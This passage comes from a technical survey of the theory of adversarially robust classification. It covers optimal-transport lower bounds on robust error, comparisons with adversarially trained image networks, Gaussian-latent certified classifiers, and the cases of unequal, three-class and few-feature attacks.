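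Dohmatob also describes how to estimate the transport cost from samples by connecting each pair of points from opposite classes that are close enough, then computing a largest matching in the resulting graph, as in the three-point example. But drawing on earlier work by Harel and Mannor, Dohmatob notes that the number of samples needed to estimate the cost between the underlying distributions grows exponentially with the number of features.

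### An adversary who moves first

Every coupling corresponds to an attack on each class, because the adversary can move both points of a free pair to their midpoint. C is therefore the smallest total variation distance that the adversary can leave between the attacked classes, and the lowest robust error is the largest standard Bayes error that the adversary can force by choosing an attack before the classifier is chosen.

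Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, treat this as a game in which the adversary picks the two attacked distributions and the learner picks the decision region. They prove that the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing only its own, so the error is the same whichever side chooses first. In the Gaussian model, the worst shift and the robust Bayes classifier form such an equilibrium. Pydi and Jog also extend Strassen's theorem to distributions of unequal mass, which covers classes of unequal size.

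An adversary who moves first may need to randomise. In an example of Dohmatob's, rescaled here to a budget of 1/2, the positive class is equally likely to lie at −1, 0 or 1 and the negative class at −1 or 1. To make the classes identical, the adversary must move half of the positive points at 0 left and half right. If all points at the same location must move together, the best attack gives a Bayes error of 5/12 instead of 1/2. Dohmatob shows that this problem does not arise when both classes have densities.

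Dohmatob concludes that practitioners should do ordinary training on adversarially augmented data instead of adversarial training. The theorem does not fully support this advice. Finding the worst attack gives the lowest possible robust error, but a classifier that is optimal for the attacked data need not be robust. In the three-point example, the adversary can move 0 and 2 to 1, and 3 and 4 to 3.5. Both labels are equally good at 1 and at 3.5, so answering +1 at 1 and −1 at 3.5 is optimal for the attacked data. But an adversary who responds to this classifier can make it wrong about 0, 4 and at least one of 2 and 3, so its robust error is at least 1/2, although 1/3 is possible. The Gaussian model has no such ties except on the decision boundary, so the advice works for that model once one has found the worst shift.

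### When the robust error is well defined

The definition of robust error has a technical gap because it uses the probability of an error set enlarged by ε, and not every set has a probability. One usually works with Borel sets, which can be built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. But Pydi and Jog (2022) show that for any ε > 0, some Borel set stops being Borel when enlarged by ε. They report that neglecting such issues has led to some incorrect proofs.

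In ordinary d-dimensional space, using the slightly larger family of Lebesgue-measurable sets fixes this. The points at a distance of exactly ε from a set have zero volume, so enlarging a Lebesgue-measurable set by ε gives another Lebesgue-measurable set. If the classes have densities, it also makes no difference whether the adversary may use the full budget or must stay just below it. Pydi and Jog also show that several definitions of robust error agree under mild conditions. The definitions differ in whether the adversary perturbs points one at a time, applies a fixed map to each class, or replaces each class with any distribution within a W_∞ distance of ε. All of them give the same robust error for Gaussian classes, so the formulas in the earlier sections still hold.

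Later work extends the theory to surrogate losses, the smooth functions that people minimise in training in place of the error count. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) proves that the learner and the adversary can swap the order of play for these losses too, even when the classes have no densities. *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (2022) uses such results to study whether minimising a surrogate also minimises the robust error.

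*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) connects the optimal attacks with the question of whether the best classifier is unique. Literal uniqueness is too strong a requirement, so the paper uses uniqueness "up to degeneracy", which means that for any two optimal classifiers, every classifier that agrees with both wherever they agree is also optimal. The optimal classifier in the three-point example is not unique in this sense. Answering +1 everywhere above −2 is also optimal there, since it gets only the negative points at 0 and 3 wrong. But a classifier that follows this rule below 0 and the earlier one from 0 upwards gets the points at 0, 2 and 3 wrong.

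### More than two classes

Bhagoji and colleagues left the case of more than two classes to future work. In that case, pairing classes two at a time can give a bound that is too low. For example, if three equally likely classes are so close that the adversary can make them all look identical, the error rates of any two classes must sum to at least 1, which gives an average error of at least 1/2. The true minimum is 2/3, because no classifier can do better than guess one class out of three.

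Drawing one point from each class jointly, instead of forming pairs, fixes this problem. The corresponding theory is multi-marginal optimal transport, which studies how to choose a joint distribution of several random variables, each with a fixed distribution, to minimize the expected value of a given function. For any such joint distribution of K equally likely classes, the robust accuracy is at most 1/K times the average, over groups, of the largest number of points in a group that one classifier could get robustly right. When all three classes look alike, this number is 1 in every group, so the robust accuracy is at most 1/3 and the error is at least 2/3, which is the correct value.

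## How trained image classifiers compare with the bound

The transport theorem also applies when each class is a finite set of equally likely images, such as a training set, and a computer can then find the lowest robust error exactly. Comparing that minimum with a trained network's robust error on the same images shows how much of the network's error no classifier could avoid.

### Counting conflicts in a dataset

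Bhagoji and colleagues take n images from each of two classes and proceed as follows:

1. Compute the distance, in the attack norm, between every image of one class and every image of the other.
2. Mark a pair as a conflict if its distance is at most 2ε.
3. Find a largest matching, which is a largest set of conflicts in which no image appears twice.
4. If the matching contains M pairs, the lowest robust error is M/(2n).

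By the transport theorem, the best classifier makes exactly one robust error per matched pair. Counting all conflicts would overestimate the minimum number of errors. For example, a badly written 3 that resembles fifty 7s causes fifty conflicts, but a classifier can resolve them all by making a robust error on that one image.

Standard software for assignment problems finds the matching. The distances need to be computed only once, but the other steps are repeated for each budget. The minimum error stays at zero until 2ε reaches the smallest distance between the classes, then rises in steps. With 2,000 images per class, each additional matched pair raises the minimum error by 0.025 percentage points.

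### What the minimum means for new images

The computed minimum robust error is exact for the sampled images, but the minimum for the population they were drawn from is usually higher. On average over samples, the population's best classifier has the same error on the sample as on the population. The sample's best classifier does at least as well on the sample, so the computed minimum is on average too low for the population.

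The difference can be large in the Gaussian model. With 1,000 features, Σ = I and ‖μ‖₂ = 2, the lowest robust error under ℓ2 attack is 15.9% at ε = 1 and 50% at ε = 2. Suppose we draw 2,000 points from each class. Two points from opposite classes are typically about 45 apart, because the noise in 1,000 features adds up, and the closest of the 4 million pairs is about 40 apart. The matching therefore stays empty until ε is about 20, ten times the ε at which no classifier can beat guessing on new points. At ε = 10, a classifier can make no robust errors on the sample, but only by memorising where the points are.

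In two dimensions, the sample fills the space much better. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, drew 1,000 points from each of three spherical Gaussians in the plane, with means at distance 3 from the origin. The minimum error on the sample matched that of a simple classifier with straight boundaries up to ε = 2.5 when the variance in each direction was 0.05, and up to ε = 2.3 when it was 0.5, so memorising individual points gained almost nothing at these budgets.

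A minimum well above zero is informative in any dimension. Replacing one image changes M by at most 1, so the computed minimum varies little from sample to sample. With 2,000 randomly drawn images per class, a standard concentration inequality shows that it exceeds the population's minimum by more than 3 percentage points in fewer than 1 in 1,000 samples. The bound works better for ruling budgets out than for identifying budgets at which robust classification is possible, since a minimum of zero may only mean that the sample is sparse. Bhagoji and colleagues suggest the latter use.

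### The 2019 comparison with trained networks

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to classes 3 and 7 in three datasets of small images: the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They computed the minimum from 2,000 training images per class.

For comparison, they trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a larger one, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, all against an ℓ2 adversary. Their attack was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves an image a small step in the direction that raises the network's loss and pulls it back whenever it gets farther from the original than the attack budget allows. In adversarial training, the network learns from images perturbed in this way. On unperturbed images, the architectures reached 99.9% accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 97% on CIFAR-10.

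Under attack, the networks' errors were above the minimum, and the gap grew with the budget. Training stopped converging beyond ε = 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10, at which point the minimum was still below the networks' errors. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 3.8 lets the adversary change every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.14, or turn 14 of its 784 pixels from black to white. A budget of 1.5 lets the adversary change each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.027.

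The true gap may be larger than the measured one, because a stronger attack might find errors that projected gradient descent misses. Both numbers refer to the same data, so the gap shows that the networks failed to fit their training images under attack, but not how well any network could do on new images.

Bhagoji and colleagues believe that training failed because, at these budgets, many of the perturbed images lay close to the decision boundary. They also found that CIFAR-10 needed a much larger budget than the other two collections before the minimum reached 1/2, and concluded that its classes are better separated. Some of that separation may come from CIFAR-10 images having about four times as many values as the others. Training still failed at a smaller budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two collections, so having well-separated training images did not make the network easier to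 train.

Pydi and Jog calculated the minimum for the same three collections, for SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and for augmented versions of all four. They also found values above zero, so no classifier can be completely accurate under those attacks, even on the training set.

### Why the ℓ∞ bound is almost always zero

Under an ℓ∞ attack, two images conflict only if no pixel differs between them by more than 2ε. When ε is well below 0.5, a single pixel that is nearly black in one image and nearly white in the other prevents a conflict. At ε = 0.5, every pair conflicts because pixel values differ by at most 1, and the minimum error is 1/2.

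For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Bhagoji and colleagues found a minimum error of zero at almost every budget ε below 0.5. Adversarial training worked up to ε = 0.4 on MNIST and 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST. For CIFAR-10, the minimum rose above zero only after ε = 0.2, but defences at the time had achieved robust classification only up to 0.1. The bound therefore couldn't explain why networks performed poorly at the budgets people were studying.

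The matching also doesn't capture the error that an ℓ∞ adversary causes by cancelling many weak features at once. In the earlier example with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, the lowest robust error at a budget of 0.05 is 2.6%. But the matching would give a minimum of zero for any realistic sample, because two points conflict only if they differ by at most 0.1 in every feature, and two sampled points typically differ by more than 5 in at least one.

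### Ten classes instead of two

With more than two classes, the calculation must also include groups of three or more images. Suppose the adversary can make any two of three equally likely images from different classes look alike, but cannot move all three to one common point. A classifier that picks at random between the two possible classes wherever two budget balls overlap is right half the time, so the lowest error is 1/2, compared with 2/3 when a common point exists. A classifier that cannot randomise still has an error of 2/3, whereas with two classes randomising never helps. In their general formulas for this example, Dai and colleagues label the accuracies as losses.

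Dai and colleagues handle this with a linear programme. They list every set of images from different classes that the adversary can move to a common point. Under ℓ2, these are the sets that fit inside a ball of radius ε. Let q_v be the probability that the classifier is right about image v under the worst perturbation. The programme maximises the average of q_v, subject to the sum of q_v over each listed set being at most 1. This constraint holds because the classifier's probabilities for different classes at the common point cannot add up to more than 1.

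Dai and colleagues could solve the full programme only for three classes because the number of sets grows so quickly. They used 1,000 training images each of planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10. The error of a large network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, did not fall much below 0.6 at a budget where the minimum was close to 0. Always answering "plane" would give an error of 0.67, so the network had learned very little that survived the attack. Even larger networks reduced the error slightly at small budgets and not at all at larger ones. The gap between the networks' error and the minimum was much wider than earlier work had found for two classes.

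For all ten classes, Dai and colleagues used the full training sets to bound the minimum from above and below. Listing only the smaller sets gives a lower bound. Going through the images in random order and keeping each one that comes before all the images it conflicts with gives an upper bound, because a single classifier can be robustly right about all the images kept.

The two bounds nearly agree at small budgets and begin to diverge at about ε = 3 for MNIST and 4.5 for CIFAR-10. Including larger sets of images had surprisingly little effect. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, the adversary can bring together 3 million sets of three images and 10 million sets of four, but including them did not change the lower bound.

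The models with the best proven robustness on a public leaderboard had 27% error on MNIST at ε = 1.52 and 44% at ε = 2. On CIFAR-10, they had 60% error at ε = 1 and 80% at ε = 2. The minimum possible error was zero in all four cases.

These differences have more than one cause. A certified error rate counts every image for which the proof fails, including some that no attack could make the model misclassify. Leaderboards also usually score models on test images, while the minimum of zero applies to training images and may not be achievable on new ones. The comparison with TRADES is cleaner because it concerns how well a network can fit its training data. Dai and colleagues suggest that, in that case, either the network can represent too limited a range of functions or the optimisation fails.

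### A Gaussian classifier behind a pretrained encoder

Another way to use the theory is to transform the images until they look Gaussian. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) train extra layers on top of FARE-4, a version of the image encoder CLIP fine-tuned to resist attacks. They leave FARE-4 unchanged. The full network turns each image into a vector z of 128 numbers, its latent representation. Training encourages each class to have a roughly spherical covariance, and for the large ImageNet collection it also penalises departures from a Gaussian shape.

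They then estimate a mean μ_k, a covariance Σ_k and a share π_k for each class k, and choose the class with the highest score

−(z − μ_k)ᵀΣ_k⁻¹(z − μ_k) − log det Σ_k + 2 log π_k.

They call this classifier ELLIPS and its combination with the encoder GENELLIPS. ELLIPS is the standard Bayes classifier for the fitted Gaussians, known to statisticians as quadratic discriminant analysis.

Because the scores are quadratic, one can calculate how far z may move before the answer could change. Let g be the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. A move of length r reduces the gap by at most 2cr + sr², where c depends on the slopes of the scores at z, and s on how much the covariances differ. Setting this equal to g gives the certified radius

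r = g / (c + √(c² + sg)).

For two classes with a shared covariance, s is zero and r is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. ELLIPS then certifies every point that the standard Bayes classifier classifies correctly and robustly, but that classifier may not be the best one under attack. Training the encoder to produce spherical classes should reduce this disadvantage, because the standard Bayes classifier is also the best one under attack when two equally likely classes share a spherical covariance.

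### From latent space to pixels

An adversary changes pixels, so a certified radius r in latent space must be converted to a radius in pixel space. If the encoder stretches distances near a given image by at most a factor L, its local Lipschitz constant, then a pixel perturbation of length ε moves the latent code z by at most Lε, and the certified pixel radius is r/L. For example, with r = 3 and L = 6, ℓ2 perturbations of length up to 0.5 do not change the predicted class. The conversion is conservative because few perturbations move z by the full Lε, and even fewer move it directly towards the decision boundary.

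The stated radius is only as reliable as the value used for L, however. Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate L with CLEVER, which extrapolates from gradients at sampled points near the image. If the true L is larger than the estimate, the radius is too large, so the "certified" accuracies are estimates rather than proofs.

The radius at a given image depends only on the scores and on L, so one can count the test images with a sufficient radius without assuming that the data are Gaussian. The Gaussian assumption matters for predicting that count from the fitted Gaussians. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the true latent distribution and the fitted one is at most κ, the certified accuracy is at most √(κ/2) below the prediction.

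In 128 dimensions, κ has to be very small for this guarantee to be useful. Even if the only error were a shift of the mean by a hundredth of a standard deviation in each coordinate, the guarantee would allow a loss of 5.7 percentage points. Every class in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet passed a test for normality, but the test measures only skewness and kurtosis and does not bound κ.

On CIFAR-10, Emmanouilidis and colleagues compare GENELLIPS with four earlier certified models:

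| ℓ2 budget in pixel space | GENELLIPS | Best of the four earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 90.1% | 86.2% |
| 0.25 | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| 0.5 | 78.2% | 60.2% |
| 1.0 | 40.5% | 39.5% |

On ImageNet, GENELLIPS reaches 45.7% at ε = 1 and 31.1% at ε = 2. The best method in that comparison, which first cleans the image with a diffusion model, reaches 67.0% and 42.2% but takes 36 minutes per image instead of under 3.

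The large improvement on CIFAR-10 is at ε = 0.5. At ε = 1, GENELLIPS still fails on 59.5% of images, close to the 60% that Dai and colleagues took from the leaderboard in 2023.

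## Unequal classes, third classes and other cases outside the formula

The solution for two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance still holds when one class is more common than the other, but there is then a trade-off between standard and robust error even if the covariance is spherical. Shifting the class means does not generally give the optimal classifier when there is a third class, when each class has a different covariance, or when the adversary can change a few features by any amount.

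### When one class is more common

For Σ = I and an ℓ2 attack, recall the rule of Dobriban and colleagues for a positive class of share π, with q = ln((1 − π)/π) and ε < ‖μ‖₂:

sign( (1 − ε/‖μ‖₂) μ·x − q/2 ).

The attack brings the two class means closer, so a point's position is weaker evidence about its label and the class sizes matter more. Dividing the rule by 1 − ε/‖μ‖₂ gives the standard Bayes rule for classes whose sizes have log-ratio q/(1 − ε/‖μ‖₂) instead of q.

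In their example, ‖μ‖₂ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, so the log-ratio doubles. The robust Bayes classifier behaves as if the negative class were 16 times as common as the positive one, rather than 4 times. Its boundary lies at 1.39 along the direction of μ, beyond the positive mean at 1, whereas the standard boundary lies at 0.69.

The standard Bayes classifier has a robust error of 20.8% here, which is worse than the 20% from always answering −1. The robust Bayes classifier has the lowest possible robust error, 18.6%, but it makes more errors on the smaller class. Without any attack, it misclassifies 65% of the positive points, compared with 38% for the standard classifier.

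Adding noise to the data gives the same classifier, as it does for equal classes, but the noise variance matters more. In this example the right variance is 1, the ridge parameter τ, but the formula from Dobriban and colleagues gives 3. With a variance of 3, the error on noisy data equals the lowest robust error, but the resulting classifier has its boundary at 2.77 and a robust error of 19.8%. The difference is harmless for equal classes with a spherical covariance, because every noise level then gives the same boundary.

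### Half-spaces grow least

The shift argument proves that this classifier has the lowest robust error. Dobriban and colleagues' proof shows more, because it tracks both errors at once. It combines Gaussian isoperimetry, the theorem that half-spaces gain the least probability when enlarged by ε, with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For these two classes, the lemma implies that among all sets with a given probability under the positive class, a half-space μ·x ≤ c has the highest probability under the negative class.

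Take any classifier, and let A be the region where it answers −1 and B the region where it answers +1. The proof then has three steps:

1. Replace A with the half-space A′ = {μ·x ≤ c} that has the same probability in the positive class, and B with the half-space B′ = {μ·x ≥ d} that has the same probability in the negative class. By isoperimetry, enlarging the new sets by ε adds no more probability than enlarging the old ones.
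2. Check that A′ and B′ leave no gap between them. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, A′ is at least as probable in the negative class as A. The probabilities of A′ and B′ in that class therefore add up to at least 1, so the two half-spaces together cover the whole space.
3. Where they overlap, trim them to a common boundary. Trimming only shrinks the error sets.

The resulting linear classifier, sign(μ·x − c), has standard and robust errors no higher than those of the original classifier. Finding the threshold c that minimizes robust error is then a one-dimensional problem with means ±(‖μ‖₂ − ε).

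Isoperimetry works this neatly because an ℓ2 ball has the same shape as a spherical Gaussian. Dobriban and colleagues extend the theorem to other covariances only when μ is an eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue λ of Σ. Half-spaces facing this direction grow most, because a shift of ε covers the most standard deviations there, but their proof assumes they grow least. Their classifier is still correct if the factor λ^(1/2) in the printed threshold is changed to λ. The shift argument proves this corrected result whenever μ is an eigenvector of Σ.

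The formula also assumes that Σ is invertible, which fails if the data lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. Dobriban and colleagues show that when some coordinates are always zero, some classifier that ignores them does at least as well as any other, for every attack norm and every distribution. One can then apply the formula within the subspace. For example, if the data lie on a horizontal line in the plane, consider a point at distance 1 from where the boundary crosses that line. An adversary must move the point a distance of 1 to reach a vertical boundary, but can reach a boundary at 45° by moving it off the line an ℓ2 distance of only 0.71.

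### The frontier between the two errors

Because some linear classifier matches or beats any given classifier on both errors, moving the threshold c traces out every trade-off worth considering. The set of pairs where one error cannot fall without the other rising is called the Pareto frontier. In the example, it runs from the standard threshold to the robust one:

| Rule | Standard error | Robust error |
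|---|---|---|
| c = 0.69, standard Bayes | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| c = 1.0 | 11.8% | 19.2% |
| c = 1.2 | 12.7% | 18.7% |
| c = 1.39, robust Bayes | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Always −1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The end points are poor trade-offs between robust and standard error. Moving from c = 0.69 to 1.0 lowers the robust error by 1.7 percentage points and raises the standard error by only 0.6 points. Moving from 1.2 to 1.39 lowers the robust error by only 0.1 points and raises the standard error by a full point.

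One can also choose a threshold for an adversary whose budget is uncertain. If ε itself is random, the best c solves

E[ e^(−m²/2) (π e^(cm) − (1 − π) e^(−cm)) ] = 0, where m = ‖μ‖₂ − ε.

Dobriban and colleagues first print this equation with a plus sign, which would leave it without a solution, but their derivation has a minus sign. If the budget is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, the best threshold in the example is 0.98.

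### The cost when the classes are equal

Dobriban and colleagues assume a spherical covariance and show that equal classes then have no trade-off between standard and robust error, because one classifier minimises both. There is a trade-off in the running example, where μ = (2, 0.5) and the covariance is not spherical (Σ = diag(1, 0.04)), and protecting against an ℓ2 budget of 0.534 raised the standard error from 0.07% to 0.54%.

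Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues bound this cost under ℓ∞ attack. Let M be the Σ⁻¹-length of μ and s the vector of signs of Σ⁻¹μ. For small enough budgets, the robust Bayes classifier's standard error exceeds the lowest possible one by at most

Φ̄(M − 2Cε²/M) − Φ̄(M), where C = ‖s‖²_Σ⁻¹ − ‖Σ⁻¹μ‖₁²/M².

In the running example, C is about 5.5 and the bound holds for ε up to 0.35. At ε = 0.3, the bound on the increase is 0.12 percentage points, and the actual increase is 0.07.

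Since the bound grows with ε², Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the increase in error can be negligible at small budgets, and that robust classifiers with near-perfect accuracy are possible in theory. Their conclusion depends on the budget being small compared with the means of the useful features. At ε = 0.5, where the classifier stops using the second feature, error increases by 2.2 points.

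They also found an odd effect of class size. An ordinary classification problem gets easier as one class becomes more common, because guessing that class is right more often. The robust Bayes classifier's standard error can instead rise at first. This happens when

μᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z*) > 2‖μ − z*‖²_Σ⁻¹,

where z* is the worst shift. For a single feature the condition reduces to ε > |μ|/2. With means ±1, variance 1 and ε = 0.8, the standard errors are as follows:

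| Share of the smaller class | Standard Bayes classifier | Robust Bayes classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 40% | 15.4% | 21.5% |
| 30% | 13.9% | 26.1% |
| 20% | 11.2% | 19.9% |

When the smaller class makes up 30% of the data, the robust classifier misclassifies 87% of that class's unperturbed points. Its robust error is 29.9%, barely below the 30% from always predicting the larger class, so it is a poor choice if accuracy on unperturbed points matters at all.

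### Nearly optimal classifiers on a line

A complicated classifier could still come close to the optimum without being linear. Dobriban and colleagues limit this possibility for one-dimensional data. Their theorem covers classifiers whose two regions are unions of intervals, with all end points between −M and M and every interval wider than 2ε. For each region, let γ be the probability of the part in which it differs from the nearest half-line, measured in the class for which that region is an error. Then

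robust error ≥ standard Bayes error + cτ( πγ₋² + (1 − π)γ₊² ),

where c is an unspecified constant and τ = ε·exp(−(M + μ)ε − ε²/2). (This τ is not the ridge parameter.)

They conclude that even approximately optimal classifiers must be essentially linear, and that the flexibility of deep networks therefore brings no clear benefit here. The inequality is too weak to show this. It compares the robust error with the lowest standard error, and the lowest robust error exceeds the lowest standard error by an amount that, like τ, is proportional to ε for small budgets. This leaves some slack even for an optimal classifier, so the inequality limits how far the classifier's regions can be from half-lines but doesn't force them to be half-lines. The shift argument does show that the exact optimum is linear, up to changes of probability zero.

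### A third class in the middle

In the earlier three-class example, never predicting the middle class can lower the robust error. To find out when it does, Dobriban and colleagues study three spherical Gaussians with unit variance whose means lie on a line. They consider interval rules, which, like the standard Bayes classifier, predict −1 below one threshold, +1 above another and 0 in between.

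If the interval assigned to the middle class has width 2ε or less, the adversary can push every middle-class point out of it. The classifier then gets none of those points robustly right, and the interval still causes errors in the outer classes. The best rule therefore has either an interval wider than 2ε or no interval.

If the means lie at −m, 0 and m, each outer class has share π₁ and the middle class has share π₀, the best thresholds for a rule that keeps the middle class are

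±( m/2 + ln(π₀/π₁)/(m − 2ε) ).

These are the two-class robust thresholds between neighbouring classes. A rule that omits the middle class has a single threshold at 0 and a robust error of π₀ + 2π₁Φ̄(m − ε). The theorem applies when ε is less than half the distance from the middle mean to the nearer outer mean, even when the spacing or the outer classes are unequal. For larger ε, the best interval rule omits at least one class.

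With the shares from that example (35%, 30% and 35%) and means at −2, 0 and 2, the robust errors are:

| Budget ε | Best rule that keeps the middle class | Best rule that drops it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.5% | 31.6% |
| 0.3 | 31.3% | 33.1% |
| 0.35 | 33.3% | 33.5% |
| 0.36 | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| 0.5 | 39.8% | 34.7% |

As ε increases from 0.35 to 0.36, the best rule abruptly loses its interval for the middle class, which had stretched from −0.88 to 0.88. The robust error hardly changes, but the standard error jumps from 20.6% to 31.6%. A small change in the class shares can have the same effect. Neither two-class robust classification nor ordinary three-class classification has such jumps.

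At the budget where the two rules tie, both are optimal under attack, but one is far more accurate on unperturbed points. Frank finds the same in two-class examples and suggests that choosing carefully among the optimal robust classifiers could reduce the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Two equally likely spherical Gaussians give a simple case. When ε = ‖μ‖₂, the rule sign(μ·x) and the rule that always answers +1 both have the lowest possible robust error, 1/2, but the first is much more accurate on unperturbed points.

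Under ℓ∞ attack, the choice to keep or drop the middle class also affects which features the classifier uses. For means at −μ, 0 and μ, Dobriban and colleagues show that the best interval rule soft-thresholds μ by ε if it drops the middle class and by 2ε if it keeps that class. Neighbouring classes are half as far apart as the outer two, so keeping the middle class lets the adversary cancel features with means up to twice as large.

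### What nobody has proved for three classes

Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that the best interval rule has the lowest robust error of all classifiers, but neither of the two-class proofs carries over.

The shift argument fails because a single shift moves the whole middle class in one direction, while the real adversary pushes some middle-class points left and others right. In the example at ε = 0.3, the most damaging shift of the three means gives a lower bound of 25.9%, well below the best interval rule's 31.3%. The argument works if the middle class is rare enough, because the optimal classifier for the shifted problem then also ignores that class. With means at −2, 0 and 2, equal outer classes and ε = 0.5, the proof covers middle-class shares up to 14%, while the best interval rule drops the middle class at shares up to 38%.

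The isoperimetric proof fails in general because some classifiers can't be matched by any interval rule on all three classes at once. Dobriban and colleagues construct a one-dimensional classifier with robust errors of 4.5%, 99.3% and 81.5% on the three classes, and show that every interval rule is worse on at least one of them. This example doesn't refute the conjecture, because the classifier's overall robust error is 71.1%, while the best interval rule's is 49.5%. The proof does work for classifiers that never predict the middle class or that keep their −1 and +1 regions more than 2ε apart.

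When the means do not lie on a line, it is hard even to guess the optimal classifier. For three equally likely classes at the corners of an equilateral triangle, Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that the standard Bayes classifier is also optimal under attack. A proof that shifts the means would have to move each one by 1.15ε, but the attack can move points by at most ε.

They make the same conjecture for regular polygons with any number of corners, without a limit on ε, but it can't hold for every ε. One counterexample is a square whose corners lie at distance 3 from the centre, with ε = 2.12. The standard Bayes classifier gives each class a 90° wedge. Shrinking a wedge by ε moves its tip to the class mean, so only a quarter of the class is still classified correctly under attack, and the robust error is 75%. Predicting only two opposite classes lowers it to 59.5%.

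### Classes with different covariances

If the classes have different covariances Σ₊ and Σ₋, the quadratic terms in the log-ratio of their densities no longer cancel. They leave −½xᵀ(Σ₊⁻¹ − Σ₋⁻¹)x, which makes the standard Bayes boundary a curved surface such as an ellipsoid.

According to Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, whether this classifier is vulnerable depends on how different the covariances are. In Dobriban and colleagues' summary of these results, when the smallest variance of one class goes to zero, almost all points of that class lie close to the optimal boundary. If both classes instead have the same spherical covariance and it shrinks to zero, all points stay far from the boundary because they gather around their class means.

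The first effect appears even with a single feature. Let the narrow class be N(0, 0.01²) and the wide class N(0, 1), equally likely. The standard Bayes classifier predicts the narrow class between −0.03 and 0.03 and has an error of 1.3%. Every point in this interval is within about 0.03 of an edge, so at ε = 0.1 the adversary can cause the classifier to misclassify every narrow-class point, and the robust error is 55%.

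A much more robust classifier exists. For two classes centred at 0 with standard deviations s₁ < s₂, the condition on robust boundaries from Frank's one-dimensional work places them at ±a, where

(a − ε)²/s₁² − (a + ε)²/s₂² = 2 ln(s₂/s₁).

In the example, a is 0.13, the robust error falls to 9.2%, and the standard error rises to 5.2%. No classifier has a lower robust error, because the coupling used to confirm the optimum for N(0, 4) and N(0, 1) in the discussion of Pydi and Jog's method also works here. Moving the boundary out by about ε protects nearly all of the narrow class and adds little error, because few wide-class points lie that close to zero.

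If the standard Bayes classifier were vulnerable, adversarial examples would be a property of the data. Richardson and Weiss constructed realistic image datasets to find out how often this is the explanation. Support vector machines with a radial basis function kernel, which compares images by their distance, consistently learned a robust classifier from these datasets, and experiments with real images showed the same trend. Where a robust classifier can be learned from the data, the vulnerability of other classifiers needs another explanation.

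In higher dimensions, nobody has a general formula for the robust Bayes classifier with unequal covariances, but *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, by Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, gives general conditions under which an optimal classifier exists.

### Attacks that change a few features

An ℓ0 adversary can change up to k features by any amount. This models attacks that replace a few words in a text or cover a small part of an object. The set of allowed perturbations is not convex, so the proof behind the quadratic programme does not apply.

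Every linear classifier fails completely, even at k = 1. If feature i has a nonzero weight, the adversary can give the term wᵢxᵢ any value and so choose the sign of the whole score. *Robust Classification Under Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) cites earlier work for the same conclusion about all piecewise linear classifiers, which include networks with ReLU activations.

The paper's alternative, called FilTrun, combines truncation with filtering. To truncate, it computes the terms wᵢxᵢ, removes the k largest and the k smallest, and adds up the rest. If an adversary makes one term enormous, truncation removes it. Changing k features moves each term in the sorted list by at most k places, so the truncated score of the attacked point differs from the full score of the original point by at most 2k times the largest |wᵢxᵢ|. The classifier is therefore safe if no single term contributes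 much to the score.

Filtering ensures this by discarding features that carry too much of the signal. The best features to keep can be the ones a classifier would discard under ℓ∞ attack. In the earlier example with one strong feature of mean 2 and 10,000 weak ones of mean 0.05, the best classifier under ℓ∞ attack used only the strong one. An ℓ0 adversary with k = 1 can overwrite that feature, so the classifier should discard it and use a truncated sum of the weak ones. With k = 3, this gives a robust error of at most about three in a million.

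For a lower bound, the paper describes an adversary who either leaves each feature's value alone or replaces it with a random one, with probabilities chosen so that the result has the same distribution in both classes. For a feature with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, the probability of replacement is 2Φ(|μᵢ|/σᵢ) − 1, where Φ = 1 − Φ̄. This probability rises from near 0 for weak features to near 1 for strong ones.

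Suppose there are 10,000 features with mean 0.01 and variance 1, which give an error of 15.9% without an attack. To remove the class information from every feature, the adversary needs to change about 80 features per point on average. If it can change up to k = 110 features, just over 1% of the total, no classifier does noticeably better than a coin toss. With k = 3, truncation keeps the error to roughly 22% or less.

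The paper finds a phase transition in this kind of example as the number of features d grows. The classifier can neutralise the attack completely if the attacker makes well below about √d changes, but no classifier beats guessing if the attacker makes well above that number. Logarithmic factors separate the two regimes. For independent features in general, the upper and lower bounds converge as d grows, so FilTrun is asymptotically optimal. Other examples have no sharp transition, and robustness trades off against accuracy.

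### Estimating the perturbation along with the class

A classifier can also be useful when the optimal one is unknown. *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani, 2021) proposes one that treats the perturbation as an unknown quantity to estimate. For each class, it finds the allowed perturbation that makes the observed point most likely, then picks the class with the highest resulting likelihood.

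For spherical noise and an ℓ∞ attack, the rule picks the class mean μₖ with the smallest

(|x₁ − μₖ₁| − ε)₊² + … + (|x_d − μₖ_d| − ε)₊².

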